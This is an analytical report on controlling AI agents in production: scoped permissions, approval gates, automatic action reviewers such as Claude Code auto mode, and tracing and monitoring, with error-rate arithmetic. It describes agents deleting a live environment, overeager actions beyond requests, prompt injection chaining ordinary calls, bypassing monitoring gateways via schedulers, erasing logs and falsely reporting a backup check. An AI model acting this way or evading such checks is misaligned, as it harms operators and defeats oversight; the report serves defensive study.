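If the Financial Times is right, Kiro made a bad decision, but the decision interrupted a service only because the credential in use allowed the deletion. If Amazon is right, the role was too broad. In either case, a role that allowed the intended repair but not deletion of the environment would have prevented the interruption.

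AI may still have contributed to the outage, despite Amazon's "user error, not AI" defence. An engineer might hold an overly broad role for years without deciding to delete a live environment, and a fixed script deletes one only if someone has written that step. An agent that chooses its own steps can turn a configuration error that had caused no harm into an outage. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the role, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. Without a public post-mortem, outsiders cannot tell whether someone had switched off the authorisation prompt or approved the deletion.

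Amazon's explanation offers little reassurance about readiness. AWS sells access controls to other companies and has long experience with them, yet by its own account it misconfigured one on a live system. The necessary tool existed, so the case is stronger evidence of a gap in how organisations apply controls than of a gap in the technology. One small incident cannot show how common such gaps are.

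### How mature the standards are

The standards for agent identity are at very different stages. The table follows NIST's account in *Back to the Future*.

| Need | Standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a running agent inside a company | SPIFFE | Available |
| Issue scoped tokens that expire | OAuth 2.0 | Available |
| Make a stolen token harder to use | Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | Available |
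| Authorise specific actions in more detail than a scope | Rich Authorization Requests | Available |
| Identify programs across several systems | WIMSE | Emerging |
| Narrow authority as one agent delegates to another | Transaction Tokens | Emerging |
| Tie a consumer's agent to its user | Work by the FIDO standards body | Early |

A company that runs its own agents on its own systems can therefore already build most of the permission set in the previous example. The tools are weakest at handling long chains of delegation and agents from outside the company.

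The Model Context Protocol is improving, but its rules still leave considerable room for broad access. Model Context Protocol (2025) required the agent's software to name the server for which it wanted a token, and the July 2026 revision keeps that rule. But authorisation remains optional. Under the protocol, tool servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the local environment instead of following the authorisation procedure. An agent most easily ends up with its operator's credentials under this arrangement.

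Permissions can also accumulate under the July revision. When a token's scope is too narrow, the agent's software should request a new token that combines the missing scope with those it requested before. If an agent reads a log, then restarts a service and later edits a setting, its final token allows all three, although it no longer needs the first two. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that supports the protocol, presents this as a clarification that helps with long-running tasks, and it does spare users repeated requests for consent. But it conflicts with least privilege, under which a permission should last only as long as it is needed. Servers can partly offset this by issuing short-lived tokens, which the protocol recommends but does not require.

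An extension gives companies more central control over agents' access. According to MLOps Community, the company's sign-in system exchanges an employee's login for a grant that works with only one tool server, and that server's authorisation system exchanges the grant for an access token. Administrators can then manage agents' access through the employee groups they already maintain, with a central record of who received what. Companies have to opt in, and employee groups that are too broad will give agents too much access.

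Government guidance is further behind. On 17 February 2026, NIST launched a programme to support industry-led standards, community-led protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promised research and guidelines in the following months, and its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) specifies that the guidelines will be voluntary.

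The concept paper by Booth and colleagues belongs to a related project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The project would produce a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products, and its first phase would exclude agents from untrusted external sources. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received over 600 formal responses. NCCoE's page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's current term for AI) still lists the project as soliciting comments. The centre has released a summary of the responses and opened an online resource hub, but it has not yet decided whether to build the demonstration.

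Researchers also lack an agreed way to test whether a permission system works well. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests should cover not just the share of attacks prevented but also wrongly refused actions, delays, the burden on users, compatibility with existing access systems and whether the audit record survives. A system that blocks every attack but also refuses one in five legitimate repairs would score well on attack prevention, but the engineers on call would probably go back to using the account-wide key.

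## Approval before an action: people and automatic reviewers

Even with carefully chosen permissions, the prod-api agent can restart its service at a bad time, such as the middle of a payment run. An approval gate adds a reviewer who can consider the timing before the restart happens. The reviewer is either a person or, increasingly, a second AI model.

### Why approval by a person wears out

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts. It uses the term "approval fatigue" for the reflexive clicking that NIST also warned about.

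The 93% approval rate alone does not prove that people were inattentive, since most proposals may deserve approval. If one proposal in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Automatic reviewers don't get tired, yet those built by Cursor and OpenAI approve 96% and 99% of what they examine. Even the later rise to 97% could be due to Claude making better proposals.

According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that the same users do push back when they read what they are approving. But people often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, rather than because they think it is dangerous.

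The best evidence is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

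Fatigue clearly made the testers worse, but it explains only a small part of the failure, because even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fewer prompts or more breaks would not have fixed that. However, the testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts. An engineer responsible for a payments database has more reason to read carefully, but it is unknown how much more carefully they would read, especially in the middle of the night.

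### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode is Anthropic's replacement for the prompts. By rule, it allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions the user has specifically allowed. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can inspect them later through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action.

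The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block an action, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again with reasoning, then confirms the block or allows the action. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower check seldom runs.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not argue for its own action, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on the company's test set of overeager actions. Leaving them out does deprive the classifier of some context. For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent chooses "job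 abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user agrees to it, even if it serves the user's goal. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, does not authorise deleting branches on a shared server. When the classifier blocks something, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. If no user is present, the program ends.

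### What the error rates mean

Anthropic tested the whole system on three sets of actions. The false-positive rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The false-negative rate was 17% on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had tried something dangerous that went beyond the user's request, and 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is based on only 52 cases, with about nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The interval also assumes that the 52 cases are typical. They come from actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so they leave out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

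To illustrate these rates in practice, we assume that 20 of 10,000 reviewed actions are harmful. The true share is unknown.

harmless actions blocked = 9,980 × 0.4% ≈ 40

harmful actions allowed = 20 × 17% ≈ 3.4

Auto mode would block about 57 actions, 40 of them harmless, so about 70% of blocks would be false alarms despite the low false-positive rate. Three or four harmful actions would still run, with a range of two to six based on the confidence interval.

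Anthropic also published figures for the fast filter without the slower check, which had a false positive rate of 8.5% and a false negative rate of 6.6%. These rates give the following results for the same 10,000 actions.

| Reviewer | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | about 850 | about 1.3 |
| Fast filter and slower check | about 40 | about 3.4 |

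The slower check thus prevents about 810 needless blocks but lets two more harmful actions through. That trade-off is good for someone editing code under version control but may be bad for a live database, particularly if the agent makes few changes. If the rate from coding carried over, an agent that makes 20 changes a day would trigger fewer than two needless flags a day with the fast filter alone, and an engineer could review those properly.

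In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This weakness matters in operations work because requests are often short. For example, "Fix the memory problem on prod-api" leaves open whether a restart during business hours is acceptable.

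### Newer and harder tests

The August experiment also tested auto mode on the testers' 1,053 dangerous commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. Using both would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Routine human approval after auto mode would therefore have added almost no protection, at least with reviewers like these. However, the commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to judge than commands whose safety depends on what the user meant.

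Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An action counted as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The result is encouraging for auto mode, but users may choose a mode according to the work, so the two groups may not be alike. A model graded the sessions, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

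Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks over two weeks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore did not come only from memorising the examples Apollo had shared.

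In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But the average success rate against those models was only 0.09% even with permission checks off, so nearly all the protection came from the models themselves. Willison (2026), a software blogger who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents, responded that he would like more independent confirmation.

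The independent evidence is less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for DevOps work, which means deploying and running software. The requests were written so that the goal was clear but the target, the extent of possible damage or the level of risk was not. The test produced 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0% of the harmful ones went through (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%). Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the harmful actions among the 160 it reviewed, and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

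Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their 70% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to the workload, and do not claim that the two results conflict. They deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so 70% is too high an estimate for ordinary work. But their tasks are more like work on operational systems than most of Anthropic's traffic is, and ambiguous requests are common in an outage. At a 70% miss rate, 14 of the 20 harmful actions in the earlier example would run. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since April but has not published a result on this benchmark.

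Some errors come from judging a command by its text. The same cleanup command may delete temporary files in one folder and source code in another, depending on a file it reads. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a reviewer called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated container with a saved snapshot. A model then reads a short report of what the command changed, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the snapshot. Of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm under Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% under six existing systems. On a second benchmark, where the harm was hidden in tools that the commands called, the figures were 7.8% for Caper and at least 35.3% for the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks.

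Wu and colleagues included auto mode among the six but used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the comparison does not measure Anthropic's own product. Caper's method can undo only what stays inside the container. Restarting prod-api affects a live service, so nobody can try it and then undo it. For such actions, a reviewer has to rely on a forecast, like the one-minute simulation that Cai and colleagues used to estimate blast radius.

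### How Cursor and OpenAI compare

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, calls its automatic reviewer Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it uses a small model that can open project files before deciding, so it can read a script instead of guessing what it does from its name. Lists of allowed commands and a sandbox handle most actions. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the rest, and about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

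Gomes and McPeak tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of Cursor's own work, plus synthetic dangerous cases. They also ran the same case repeatedly, because the reviewer sometimes allowed an action six times out of ten and blocked it the other four. They took this as a sign that its instructions were unclear and tightened them. Their figures show that Auto-review interrupts people less, but not how much harm it lets through, because they report no false-negative rate.

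OpenAI has a product of the same name for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

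| Reviewer | What it blocks | Harmful actions it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% of harmless calls | 17% of 52 real cases; 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic cases |
| Cursor Auto-review | about 4% of reviewed actions | not published |
| Codex Auto-review | about 1% of reviewed actions | 9.7% of synthetic overeager cases; 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

Readers cannot use the table to rank the products, because Cursor's 4% includes correct blocks, whereas Anthropic's 0.4% counts only mistakes. Anthropic's results also suggest that synthetic cases may be easier to catch than real ones. Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer does not guarantee security.

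In OpenAI's example, the sandbox made 93% of the decisions unnecessary for both the person and the reviewer. Tighter limits on what an agent can reach therefore also reduce approval fatigue, and they don't depend on anyone's judgement in the moment.

### What people miss when they do look

Clicking through prompts is the weakest form of human review, so it matters how well people review when they have time and a reason to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions had warned all participants that those checks covered only basic functions.

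Participants fixed 28 of the 71 planted defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. They fixed 27.8% in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Practice may explain some of that improvement. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants' sense of having checked thoroughly predicted success to some extent, but their confidence that the code was right did not. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 for defects that participants caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the one they caught. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant had rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

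That rating was useful only when compared with the same person's usual rating. People who generally called themselves thorough did not reliably spend longer or run more tests than people who rated themselves lower. A manager therefore learns little when one engineer reports checking a change "very carefully" and another "fairly carefully". Time spent was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed.

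In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond what the study required, and few of the 43 failures came from doing nothing. But in 34 of those failures, participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Many reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In another five failures, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not recognise what it meant.

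An obvious failure by the agent made participants more alert, though perhaps only briefly. When a hidden defect came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the result holds up, reliable agents are hard to supervise because they rarely give reviewers a reason to worry.

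The 39% average is not a reliable estimate for other settings. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different choice of defects would have given a different average. Reviewing a function also differs from approving a restart.

Interviews with working developers suggest that similar habits exist outside the laboratory. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent and reviewing the result. They rarely watched an agent while it worked.

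Developers relied on shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. They treated its plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas, where they were least able to notice a mistake. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the workload, and relying on passing tests is quite reasonable when the tests are good. But it would have missed every planted defect in the experiment, because all of that code passed its checks.

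Not every developer took these shortcuts. One read and approved every line of code that other systems depended on. The interviews cannot show how often the shortcuts led to harm. These developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, and longer tasks would leave more to review and probably make the shortcuts more tempting.

### Saving people for the decisions that need them

Anthropic describes the 17% miss rate as a large improvement for users who had switched off all the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who had carefully reviewed each action. Given how the testers performed, few users may have been that careful. Anthropic still wants people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

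Carefully reviewing every action would also take too long. At one minute each, 10,000 actions would take a person about four working weeks. Reviewing only the 57 actions that auto mode blocks would take less than an hour, but it would miss the three or four harmful ones that auto mode allows. It is therefore safer to have a fixed rule that sends the most damaging actions to a person, whatever the classifier decides. On prod-api, the rule might cover any change to the storage volume, the backups or the roles.

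Some of Anthropic's customers already work roughly this way. *Running auto mode in production*, which Vorwerck (2026) wrote for the company, describes an engineer at the software firm Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers prohibit the most dangerous commands in their settings, so the classifier cannot approve them. These case studies are a vendor's success stories and include no error rates, but the practice is sensible.

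Human reviewers still have to be good at catching dangerous requests, and an organisation can measure this with the method from the August experiment. It can occasionally show its own engineers dangerous-looking requests that would have no effect if approved, and count how many they refuse. Fifty such requests would give a usable first estimate. If the engineers refused 45, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from about 79% to 96%, far above the paid testers' 13.6%.

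## Monitoring: from recorded steps to an alarm

Even a good approval gate lets some harmful actions through, and an agent with pre-approved commands may run many of them without anyone reviewing them. Monitoring has to catch harmful actions soon enough for someone to limit the damage. It works in five stages, and a failure at any stage can mean that the on-call engineer isn't alerted and the agent carries on.

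| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the agents | Accounts, API keys, software subscriptions | A list of agents and owners | An agent is missing from the list |
| Record their steps | Model calls, tool calls, results | Traces in a common format | The trace lacks steps or details |
| Attribute each action | Traces, identity and approval records | An agent and a responsible person | A shared account hides who acted |
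| Compare | Attributed traces, rules, past behaviour | Suspicious actions | Harm looks normal, or normal work looks harmful |
| Alert | Suspicious actions, on-call lists | An alarm to someone who can act | Too many alarms, or the wrong recipient |

### Finding the agents

Most organisations keep an inventory of their servers and applications, but an agent may be neither, so the inventory can miss it. David Baum told TechTarget that one online application may contain three, five or ten AI features, each with its own access to data. The sign-in system shows an account or a token, but not whether an agent is using it.

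Baum describes several ways companies lose track of AI agents. A developer builds one as a side project, changes jobs and forgets to turn it off. A department connects one to systems that other departments run. Software vendors add agents to products their customers already use, and often enable them by default. When a board asks how many agents the company has, he says, the most common answer is probably still "I don't know". Baum sells a remedy, but a company can easily check for the problem by listing every non-human credential that changed a live system in the past three months and asking who owns each one. That search would still miss agents that run under an employee's own account.

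### A common format for traces

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines standard formats for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to model calls, tool calls and agent tasks. The basic unit is a span, which records one operation with its start and end. As OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows, a trace has a top-level span for the agent's task, with further spans beneath it for each model call and each tool call. A short trace of the prod-api repair might look like this, with invented names and times:

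```
invoke_agent sre-agent              03:47:10 to 03:50:25
  chat                              model chooses what to check
  execute_tool read_metrics         memory 94%
  chat                              model recommends a restart
  execute_tool restart_service      accepted
  execute_tool read_metrics         memory 42%
```

Each line stands for a record with more fields. The next table lists the fields an engineer would need for the restart. The last column follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

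| Field | Value for the restart | In the AI conventions? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | sre-agent, 2.3 | Yes |
| Model | Exact model name | Yes |
| Start, end and any error | 03:49:02 to 03:49:43, no error | Yes |
| Tool and call ID | restart_service, call 17 | Yes |
| Arguments | service = prod-api | Yes, but off by default |
| Result | accepted | Yes, but off by default |
| What started the task | High-memory alert | No |
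| Responsible person | Engineer on call | No |
| Approval | Approved at 03:48:50 | No |
| Permission used | Restart prod-api, expires 04:02 | No |
| Effect on the service | 38 seconds of downtime | No |

With the standard settings, the trace would show that the agent called restart_service but not which service it restarted. OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts, tool arguments and results by default because they can contain personal data or secrets. For live systems where this is a concern, it recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the trace, so that fewer people can read the content.

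Recordings can also omit tool calls altogether. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for this kind of data, shows that one line of Python can start recording calls to OpenAI's models. But applications often run the tools in their own code, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add recording by hand wherever automatic recording doesn't cover. A team that adds only the one line might record every conversation with the model but miss all the restarts.

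### How settled the conventions are

OpenTelemetry still gives its AI conventions the status "Development", so field names may change. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), the mid-2024 versions were sparse and did not cover tools or agents. Version 1.37 introduced a proper structure for messages in mid-2025, and later versions filled in gaps. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository, which had no official release as of 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

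Libraries that adopted an early version are supposed to keep using its field names until the user opts in to the new ones, so two libraries can both follow the rules and still produce different records. Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns that a mismatched name produces a zero on the dashboard and no error message. For example, if the library stores the tool's name in a field that the alarm for deleted volumes doesn't read, an agent could delete a volume without setting off the alarm, and the dashboard would show no deletions.

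Groves found other faults when he compared libraries. One attached tool calls to the span above them instead of giving each its own, so a rule that searches for tool spans would find nothing. He is still optimistic, and rates the output of several agent frameworks, including Microsoft's, as close to the specification. He advises inspecting the raw records rather than trusting claims of compatibility. A company can do this with little effort by having a test agent call each of its tools once and checking that every call appears in the records. The unsettled format makes monitoring more laborious, but a careful team can still stick to one version and build on it.

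### Linking an action to a person

An investigator may need to know who requested an action, who approved it and who owns the agent. These can be three different people. If an alert started the task, nobody requested it, so the owner's name matters more.

The record should also include the permission used for each action. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and compared logging methods by ten criteria. One is whether the log includes the permission that determined whether the action was allowed, and an agent's identity alone does not satisfy it. If the trace omits the permission, a restart the prod-api agent made with its fifteen-minute permission could look identical to one it made with an account-wide key found in a script, though only the second would justify waking someone.

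Investigators must also be able to trust the record. Dehghantanha notes that an attacker may try to cover their tracks, and the hypothetical patching agent in the Australian guidance erased firewall logs because someone asked it to. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-evident traces, in which any later change is detectable. The design in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) sends each event to an isolated logging environment. In either case, the agent's credential should not allow it to edit or delete the log.

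### What a trace leaves out

*Trace coverage* is the share of an agent's actions that appear in its trace:

trace coverage = actions recorded in the trace / actions the agent took

The trace doesn't show the total number of actions the agent took, so the organisation needs a second record to measure the trace's coverage. If the cloud provider's log contains 1,000 changes made with the agent's credentials and the trace contains 950 of them, coverage of those changes is 95%. Some organisations also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If they keep one trace in ten, chosen at random, there is a 90% chance that the trace of any given harmful task will not be kept.

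In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) studied the closely related problem of which actions pass the point where a control can check them. They listed 15 paths by which an agent can act and eight places or arrangements for the control. A common choice is a gateway, a program between the agent and its tool servers that can read the full content of the requests passing through it. But the agent can bypass the gateway by starting a tool server on its own machine or opening a network connection directly.

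By their analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every arrangement except monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system. One is a background process that keeps running after the tool call returns, and another is a task the agent gives to a scheduler. If an agent schedules a clean-up script for 5 AM, the gateway may record the scheduling but not the script's deletions.

Kernel monitoring records nearly everything the agent's processes do, but it doesn't capture the content of requests, and it includes activity from unrelated processes. Using both kinds of record is therefore better than using one. Toyoda and colleagues checked their predictions against kernel records with real products, but their test workload exercised only four of the 15 paths. The results for the other 11 are based on analysis.

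Even 100% coverage would not guarantee that monitoring detects harm. The trace records the call and whatever the tool returned, which may be only "accepted". Suppose the restart of prod-api cuts off a payment run, and the payment service then charges 300 customers twice. The trace contains every step the agent took and shows no errors, because the damage happened in a system the agent never called. To detect it, the organisation has to connect the trace to measurements from the payment service, such as the number of duplicate charges in the few minutes after the restart.

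An agent can also cause harm by failing to act. For example, it may report that it checked the backup when it never called the backup tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) acknowledges that its monitor cannot detect this fabrication, because without a tool call there is no result to compare with the claim. A rule requiring a backup check before every deletion would catch the missing step, but someone must have written the rule beforehand.

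### Rules, habits and model judges

The simplest rules, such as "never delete a backup", apply to a single tool call, so they miss harm that arises from a combination of calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a prompt injection can lead an agent through a harmful sequence of individually ordinary calls. Reading the customer table and sending an email are each normal for many agents, but emailing the table to an outside address is not. *AgentLTL* (2026) proposes a language for rules about the order of steps, which a program can apply to both old traces and a running agent.

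A monitor can also compare an agent's actions with its past behavior. If the prod-api agent usually restarts a service twice a week, ten restarts in an hour should raise an alarm. However, agents vary their methods even when nothing is wrong, so an unusual step is weaker evidence of a problem than it would be for a fixed script. Agents are also busiest during an outage, when the system itself is behaving abnormally.

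*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) examines another problem with live systems, which is that they often change between when an agent reads them and when it acts. A rule that blocks the agent's action after any change will block many harmless actions, because most changes are irrelevant to what the agent is about to do.

A language model can judge whether a trace makes sense in context, so it can recognise misconduct that nobody wrote a rule for. According to *Efficient Auditing*, this costs more, takes longer and carries a higher risk of false alarms. The paper proposes using fixed rules to choose which pending actions a model should audit, and letting that model block them. Anthropic's auto mode similarly runs its slower check only on actions that a fast filter has flagged.

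### A million calls a day

Suppose an organisation's agents make a million tool calls a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

true alarms = 100 × 90% = 90

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.5% ≈ 5,000

The monitor raises about 5,090 alarms a day, or one every 17 seconds. Only 1.8% of them are true, so an engineer would check about 56 false alarms for each true one. The monitor misses the other ten harmful calls.

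If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the day's alarms take 424 hours, which would occupy 53 people on eight-hour shifts. Few organisations would hire that many people. They would more likely check a few alarms and ignore the rest, or raise the threshold until the number of alarms was manageable and miss more harmful calls as a result. The next table shows how much various improvements would help.

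| Change to the monitoring | False alarms | True alarms | Hours of checking a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 90 | 424 |
| Detect 99% instead of 90% | 5,000 | 99 | 425 |
| Cut the false-positive rate to 0.05% | 500 | 90 | 49 |
| Check only the 50,000 calls that change live systems | 250 | 90 | 28 |

The last row is correct only if all 100 harmful calls are among the 50,000, which would not be the case if some agents leaked data just by reading it. Even so, narrowing what the monitor examines can save more work than making it ten times more accurate. Good permissions also help, because the monitor doesn't have to raise alarms about calls that agents cannot make.

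The arithmetic probably overstates the work, since false alarms tend to repeat. If the monitor flags the same nightly job 200 times, an engineer can check it once and add an exception. Grouping alarms by task would also save time. But exceptions accumulate, and this one would help an attacker who imitates the nightly job.

The alarm then has to reach someone who can stop the agent. Qi and colleagues include alert and takeover channels, with defined roles and escalation rules, among the basic parts of an agent system. A security analyst who can read the alarm but cannot revoke the credential has to find a colleague who can. If that takes half an hour, an agent working at Baum's rate of 200 actions an hour can take another 100 actions. Dehghantanha proposes measuring the time to contain an attack. An organisation can estimate this by triggering a harmless test alarm in the middle of the night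 without warning the staff.

### How well monitors have performed

A monitor can score well on some published tests and still not raise reliable alarms in operational work. *NEXUS* (2026) tested a monitor that combines nine fixed rules with a risk score. It reports F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of harmful cases a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are true. The monitor scored 0.949 on 128 synthetic cases and 0.861 on R-Judge, a set of 564 agent records. It scored 0.591 on AgentHarm, where harmful and harmless tasks use the same tools. Operational work has the same overlap, because the tool that deletes a useless log can often delete a backup too.

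F1 also depends on how common harmful calls are in the test. The monitor in the million-call example would score about 0.94 on a test in which half the calls were harmful, but about 0.03 on the organisation's real traffic. A buyer therefore needs to know the false-positive rate on ordinary work, preferably the buyer's own.

When papers do report the false-alarm rate, it can be very high. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites a test in which formal rules caught most attacks in recorded traces but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, 10,000 harmless runs a day would produce 2,930 false alarms. The rules might still be useful for choosing which runs a second monitor should examine.

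Some inexpensive monitors do no better than chance. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* tested one that withheld an agent's answer when the records of its tool use looked wrong. Of the answers flagged by the monitor's most useful check, 85% were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers. Another check did worse than chance, partly because it mistook list numbers and parts of dates for figures it should verify. In one comparison, the monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks. Without the monitor, the agent got 100 of these wrong, but a random selection of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. The test covered wrong answers rather than damage to live systems, but it shows why monitors need to be compared with random flagging.

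A different approach is to read the model's internal activity. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained a detector to detect when a model was about to skip a tool call it needed. The model skipped 34.2% of such calls in the test, and the detector flagged 258 of the 343 omissions, or about 75%. This is promising because an ordinary trace doesn't show that a call was skipped. But the test data was similar to the detector's training data, and the method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

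### Finding out what went wrong

After an alarm, someone has to work out which step caused the trouble. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains that an agent can make a bad decision early on and show no sign of failure until many steps later. The record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), most of them irrelevant to the failure. The paper considers finding the cause of a failure in such long records an open problem.

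Models do well on an easier version of the task. *AutoRAS* (2026) compared four models' answers with human labels on 100 agent runs, checking each run for nine types of failure. The models agreed with the human labels on 95% to 97% of the 900 questions, and the cheapest model cost 17 cents for the whole set.

Those percentages are less impressive than they sound. If the typical run had one of the nine failures, a model that always answered "no" would be right 89% of the time. If errors were independent, a model with 95% accuracy on each question would get all nine right for about 63% of runs. The runs also came from exam questions and mathematics problems, where no service was down and the agent had not changed anything. The results support using a model to sort traces or suggest a cause, but an engineer should confirm the cause before reversing changes.

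### Watching is easier to install than stopping

The evidence on how widely organisations use tracing and automatic enforcement is indirect. Major coding assistants now support tracing or similar records. According to *Inside the LLM Call*, GitHub's Copilot in the VS Code editor exports traces, OpenAI's Codex exports logs and metrics, and Claude Code exports logs, metrics and, in beta, traces. Copilot users have to switch the export on, so support for tracing does not show how many people use it.

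Huo and colleagues find that developers may inspect traces when something breaks but rarely turn what they learn into automatic checks. They cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7% to 8% of tests concerned matters such as security, privacy, performance and resilience. Developers run these tests on their code, so the figure doesn't measure how many live agents have rules that block actions, but it suggests that many teams don't systematically check everything they can see.

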